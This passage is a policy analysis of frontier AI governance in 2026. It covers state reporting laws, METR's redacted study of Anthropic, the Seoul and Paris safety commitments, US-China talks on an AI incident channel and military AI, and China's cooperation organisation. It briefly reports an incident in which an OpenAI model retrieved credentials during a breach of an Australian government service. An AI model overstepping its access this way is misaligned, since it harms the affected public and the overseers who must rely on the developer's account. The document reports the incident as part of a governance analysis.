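California's law comes closest to filling the gap. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally, and to send the state summaries of their risk assessments, by default every three months. Its main weakness is the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not reach. Developers also assess the risks themselves, and officials receive only a summary.

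The federal government can act quickly against a model once customers have it. In June 2026, Anthropic took two of its newest models offline to comply with a government directive, SecurityWeek reported. But an agency cannot issue an order about a model it doesn't know exists, and it may not know about a model that a company hasn't released.

An Australian parliamentary committee has recommended that companies be allowed to train models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted independent experts to work inside leading AI companies and report what they find. The training condition would apply long before a model is sold, and would cover models that are never sold. But developers can train elsewhere, so the same condition would be far more powerful in the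 United States, where they already have most of their computing power.

### Outsiders see what developers show them

METR's study of Anthropic is one of the most thorough outside studies of a frontier developer. The company gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and interviews with researchers. METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considered this very uncertain.

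Outsiders could not have worked out METR's figure. It was higher than Anthropic's earlier published estimate of 1.7 times because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version understated how much progress was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

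Anthropic's agreement with METR let it remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions included METR's analysis of what might slow progress down. In its published conclusion, METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this and had changed its mind several times. Readers cannot check its reasoning on this question, which matters most for how soon rules are needed.

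Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, since publishing a list of what speeds up AI research would probably make the race worse. But it justifies withholding the evidence only from competitors, not from a regulator required to protect it. Factories already admit chemical weapons inspectors, who see trade secrets under confidentiality rules.

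METR has no such right of entry. Anthropic chose to invite it and decided what to show it. METR takes no payment for its work, but it depends on the companies for access to their models. None of this suggests that METR softened its findings, which were uncomfortable for a company about to sell shares to the public. But a developer with more to hide would probably not have invited METR.

Even if reporting were mandatory, outsiders would still need to check what companies report. In its first email to Services Australia, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Later that month, it said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials. The company most likely learned more in between, but Australia had to rely on OpenAI's account both times.

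Several bodies could do part of this checking. The government safety institutes have technical staff and can handle secrets, but the American one depends on agreements with developers. Under the Australian plan, the country's AI Safety Institute would run the tests and the regulator could punish a company that refused them. Securities law also helps a little, because a company that sells shares must tell investors about serious risks to its business. In a filing on 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold in its own safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. But such filings are meant to protect investors, so they may leave out dangers that fall mainly on other people.

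### What companies promised in Seoul and Paris

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework defining which risks from its models would be intolerable before the next summit, in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those limits. These commitments go further than any binding law on frontier AI, although each company sets its own limits.

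The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026, signed by Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists these states along with ten companies and four civil society groups. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories would also publish non-sensitive risk assessments in a standard format, so that readers could compare models.

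| | Seoul commitments (2024) | Paris Call (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 at first, later 20 | 10 |
| Leading developers that signed | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Zhipu AI | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Strongest promise | Not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's own limits | To allow outside tests, share warnings and shut down failing systems |
| Deadline | February 2025, for the frameworks | None |
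| Penalty for breaking it | None | None |

Only five of the original 16 Seoul companies signed in Paris: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. The American and Chinese governments did not sign either. Of the five states that supply the chip industry, only the Netherlands signed.

The Paris Call improves on the Seoul commitments in one important way, because governments joined and made promises themselves. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that the text stresses the need for legal frameworks that give companies certainty and protect citizens "in case of large-scale damages". If the six states write such laws, the Call will have done more than the Seoul commitments did. The Call would not have settled much about the Medicare breach, though, because a promise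 of early warning without a deadline leaves open whether four weeks is early enough.

Companies have a mixed record of keeping such promises. By the end of 2025, METR had counted 12 companies with published frameworks, so 8 of the 20 Seoul signatories still had none well after the deadline. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report and published a short one about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

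A fuller study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about the commitments they had made since 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they did not describe in public, so the scores depend as much on disclosure as on conduct. The results are still poor, and the only penalty for breaking these commitments is public criticism.

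Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the Paris Call, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Consumer protection law offers a limited substitute. The US Federal Trade Commission can take action against a company that misleads its customers, and a broken public promise about safety might qualify. But the agency would have to choose to bring the case, and the present administration prefers to leave safety to voluntary cooperation.

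### Who gets a seat

Companies also help set the agenda. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, launched the AI for Good Global Commission. It has more than 40 members, including heads of state, UN officials and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the commission has no members from civil society or universities and that the American and Chinese governments are absent.

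The commission's task is to widen access to AI, build trust and narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. Its model is a broadband commission that the ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010, and about a quarter of the world's people are still offline. The AI commission cannot make rules, so company influence over it is less dangerous than influence over a regulator would be, but who sits on it affects which problems get attention. Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert who signed an open letter criticising the commission, argues that civil society groups are the quickest to hear from people AI has harmed.

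Most states also have little say over how companies build frontier AI. Chesterman criticises writers on AI governance for asking what "we" should do, because the word hides how unevenly power is distributed. It appears more than 400 times in the book he reviews. The UN's Global Dialogue comes closest to giving every country a voice, but a government that speaks there has no say in what OpenAI tests, even if the model is later used on one of that government's own websites.

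Countries without an AI industry may have less influence over technical standards than it seems, because taking part is expensive. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for testing foundation models, the large models that other products run on, and a state-backed Chinese academy is leading the work to turn it into a practical testing system. Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales and the French and Korean governments support another ITU group, which is working on how to verify the identity of AI agents. That work could help in cases like the Medicare breach, because a website that could identify an agent and its owner would not have to wait for the developer's email.

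## Whether the United States and China will accept binding limits

Most frontier AI developers are subject to either the US or the Chinese government, so any plan that depends on state consent eventually needs both governments to agree. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to hold talks and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither announced any limit on what companies in his country may build.

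### The summits in Beijing and Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had made no formal announcement by then, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that it was hard to put them on "when we are competing with each other". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the talks to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

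The first written terms came out of Xi's visit to Washington in late September. Each government published its own version, and the two versions, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word. The two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House added that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). When asked, the Chinese foreign ministry did not confirm this and said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported.

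Neither text defines "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end of the line. In early December, neither government had said whether the channel was working, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*.

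A working channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power station, the US government could explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But officials can pass on only what they know, and OpenAI itself took about eight weeks to notice the Medicare breach. The other government also has to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

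Optimists can cite the agreements the United States and the Soviet Union made in 1963. The two countries agreed on their hotline in June, and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty needed no inspectors because each side could detect such tests from a distance. A limit on AI training would be much harder to check, and Trump did not sound interested in one after the September summit. "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters, as quoted in The Irish Times' *A global scheme for AI*.

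### Shenzhen and the military understanding

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it both as a rule that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and as a rule that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A ship's defences that automatically shoot down incoming missiles would break the first rule but probably comply with the second.

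No written statement from the talks contains the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice. Xi's remark about human control fits Bessent's account but does not mention the military.

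An earlier understanding on nuclear weapons was narrower and better documented. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their summaries, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. It is unclear whether formal AI talks led to this understanding. aisafetychina credits the first official dialogue, held in Geneva that May, but Asia Financial reported that those talks were not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions.

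| Subject | In writing | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | Yes, in both governments' September texts | Due to meet in November; no published results |
| Channel for incidents | Yes, in both September texts | No word on whether it works; "incident" undefined |
| Human control over nuclear weapons use | Yes, in both governments' 2024 summaries | No means of checking |
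| Human involvement in other military decisions | No | Only Bessent has described it |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Only in Bessent's speech of 10 November | Bessent expected it; no published results |

A dialogue and a channel commit the two governments to communicate. Nothing in the table stops either country from training a particular model.

### The chip rule three days earlier

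On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department released its rule on remote access to advanced chips. China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion. Bessent had presented the AI dialogue in a speech a week before. He had also pushed the rule through, according to a Politico report cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

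Chip controls give Washington something to trade. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain behind the trade truce, in which the United States held off on new technology restrictions and China kept supplying critical minerals. The new rule also threatens China's access to rented data centres abroad, which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast would supply nearly a third of the country's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

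So far, though, Washington has traded restraint on chip controls for minerals and lower tensions. It has not publicly offered chips in return for safety rules. Such an offer would be hard to make because Trump and Bessent want to preserve the American lead, and selling China the best chips would shrink it. The chips Washington is willing to sell may also be less valuable to Beijing than they were. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply. The day after the rule came out, shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 per cent.

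Beijing would also have to believe that any concession it received would last. A government that sees new export controls appear three days before a summit has little reason to think accepting inspectors would end the controls.

The export controls have not stopped the United States and China from talking. China objected to them at the Geneva meeting in 2024, as Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reported, but still agreed to further talks. In Shenzhen it promised more cooperation on AI within days of threatening retaliation. The controls probably make a binding agreement somewhat harder, because they strengthen China's suspicion that American safety proposals are meant to hold it back. But there is no sign that they have blocked a deal Washington was otherwise ready to sign.

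### What China says it wants

China says it supports global governance of AI, with the United Nations as the main channel. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that states should form a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He criticised Pax Silica as an exclusive circle that forces countries to pick sides. Xi has presented China's own initiatives as a response to developing countries that want a share of the technology.

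This position is more favourable to international institutions than the American one, but it would constrain China little at present, because a framework that needs consensus would let Beijing reject any rule it disliked. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to secret model weights and training processes. A treaty with inspectors would require roughly that access. China has not had to refuse such a treaty in public, because the United States has opposed global governance first.

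Chinese scholars have been more specific about what Beijing might accept, though they don't speak for the government. Around the May summit, aisafetychina collected their views. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said a sweeping framework between the two countries was unrealistic and suggested narrower work, such as joint exercises and shared terms for describing risks. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the nuclear understanding to Britain, France and Russia. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured exchanging incident reports and methods for evaluating models, but said China would not accept a compliance system that the United States defined alone. These proposals would all be easier to agree on than a cap on training, and some would make a cap easier to negotiate later.

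Some establishment writing in China treats AI as a shared danger. Just before the May summit, the official newspaper People's Daily described AI safety risks as "increasingly apparent" and as a challenge for both countries, aisafetychina reported. An essay of 13 May from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, warned that a loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial security problems. It argued that only China and the United States could lead other countries towards an effective framework. The essay is not government policy, and a government that fears a technology can still want to have it first. But the argument that both powers would rather hold back together depends on both seeing the danger, and Trump has dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To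 Slow Down AI*.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's proposed organization now exists formally and partly in practice. Twenty-nine states, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By 12 August, 38 states had signed. China was the first to ratify the agreement, as La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026) reported in November. No member of the G7 or the EU has joined.

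It is less clear whether the agreement is in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date it came into force, but the Russian decree accepting the agreement took effect the same day, so the date may apply only to Russia. Members have already held a first summit in Beijing, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

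Anna Sytnik describes the organization's terms in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Each member has one vote on the council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority, so no single member has a veto, unlike in the Wassenaar Arrangement. However, the organization covers only civilian AI, has no permanent body of independent scientists, and settles disputes through consultation. Companies may donate money, and the agreement doesn't limit how much one donor can give.

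The organization plans to coordinate technical standards, train specialists and run joint projects. This work could matter a great deal to a country that wants cheap AI and help using it, but it would do little to restrain a frontier developer in China or elsewhere. At the Beijing summit, an Iranian official urged other countries to counter the military use of AI, which the founding agreement does not cover.

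### Whether a treaty would change anything

Many treaties change very little. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues gathered 224 studies of the effects of particular treaties and pooled the results of the 82 more rigorous ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on subjects such as human rights, the environment and security mostly did not. Enforcement was the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed able to improve these results.

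This gives limited support for conditional access to chips. The exception covers treaties about trade and finance, so it does not show that a safety treaty would work if its members enforced it with trade bans.

Averages of this kind are also hard to interpret because states choose which treaties to join. Suppose ten countries join a treaty and eight of them already followed its rules. Simply comparing members with outsiders would attribute all ten countries' compliance to the treaty, although it changed the behavior of two at most. The comparison can also understate a treaty's effect if governments save treaties for their hardest problems. And when every country joins, as with the Montreal Protocol, there are no outsiders to compare with.

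Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in 1993 that most treaty breaches come from vague wording or weak administration, so help works better than punishment. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance looks good mainly because most treaties require little, and that more demanding ones need penalties. The Hoffman results fit the second view better, and so does this case, since neither the United States nor China would break an AI treaty for lack of trained officials.

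No court or agency could punish either power, so each would have to punish the other, most simply by ending its own restraint. The invented game between countries A and B illustrates when that threat might be enough. Each country gets 3 points a year if both are strict and 2 if both are lax. A country that cheats secretly gets 4 until the other finds out and becomes lax too. Cheating therefore gains one point for each year it stays hidden and loses one for each year afterwards. If a government values each year's points 10 per cent less than the previous year's, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for at least seven years (0.9⁷ is just under one half). If a government discounts the future by 40 per cent a year, perhaps because it faces an election, cheating is worthwhile if it stays hidden for two years.

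By this reckoning, even slow and imperfect inspections could sustain an agreement, but only if a cheater's rival can still retaliate effectively. A government that expects two years of secret work to give it a permanent lead has no reason to fear retaliation in the third. The more decisive leaders believe superintelligence will be, the less they can rely on the threat of retaliation to prevent cheating.

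### What other states can do

Chatham House observes that many developing countries put access to AI ahead of regulating it, and that worry about access has made middle powers less willing to pursue strict rules. Several countries are trying to belong to both the American and Chinese groups. Kazakhstan joined the American group, Pax Silica, in June and China's organization a few weeks later. Singapore, also a Pax Silica member, was still considering China's invitation. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries joining both could lose their place in Pax Silica.

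Middle powers have more leverage over companies if they act together and ask for the same thing. Suppose a safety test costs a developer $50 million, and the developer makes a profit of $20 million in each of ten countries. If only one country requires the test, the developer will leave that country. If all ten accept the same test, the developer pays $50 million to keep $200 million and has good reason to stay. If each requires its own test, the ten tests cost $500 million and the developer leaves all ten countries. The 32 states that support the Norwegian and Finnish call for control of frontier models could therefore gain more from agreeing on one test than from finding more signatories.

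The United States and China could also agree on a common form and deadline for reporting incidents. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, told the Doha Forum on 5 December that Western countries and China should set up an AI hotline, report incidents and coordinate their safety assessments, according to Hà Nội Mới. A wider hotline would help countries such as Australia, which are not part of the channel between Washington and Beijing.

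Countries that host large data centres, such as Malaysia and Singapore, could also make safety tests a condition for renting out more than a certain amount of computing power. This would affect Chinese developers more than American ones, which do most of their training at home. Tenants could move to a country with weaker requirements, so the condition would work best if the main hosts in the region acted together.

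Other states can also develop ways to verify an agreement before the United States and China want one. Sweden proposed a group of government scientists, which began working out in 1976 how to detect underground nuclear tests with a worldwide network of seismic stations. Their work became the basis for monitoring under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The United States and China signed that treaty but never ratified it, and it is still not in force. Yet neither country has announced a nuclear test since the 1990s, and the monitoring network operates anyway. Middle powers could fund similar work on verifying AI training without waiting for anyone's consent, although they would need access to large clusters of chips to test their methods.

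### The new Congress

Democrats take control of both houses of the US Congress in January 2027. They can't make Trump negotiate an AI treaty, and ratifying one takes two thirds of the senators present. The Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. An ordinary law needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

Congress has more influence over bills that the president needs, such as the annual defence bill. Democrats could attach a requirement to test frontier models or report dangerous incidents, and Trump would have to accept it or veto the whole bill. Either requirement would do more for an international agreement than another summit. A reporting requirement would tell Washington about incidents in time to use the new channel, and a testing requirement would give it a domestic standard to ask other countries to match.

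Some Democrats want to go much further. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. The president would almost certainly veto such a bill, and many members of both parties would ask why American companies should stop while Chinese ones continued.

The same majority could also make relations with China more difficult. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls. If Congress wrote those controls into law, a president would need its approval to relax them in return for Chinese concessions. Trump and Xi plan to meet once more before the new Congress sits, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce expires on 10 January.

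New committee chairs will be able to hold hearings on what the two leaders have agreed. A 2022 law requires the administration to send Congress the text of important non-binding agreements, which could include the terms of the incident channel. If nobody wrote down the understanding on military AI, the committees would have to question the officials who were present.
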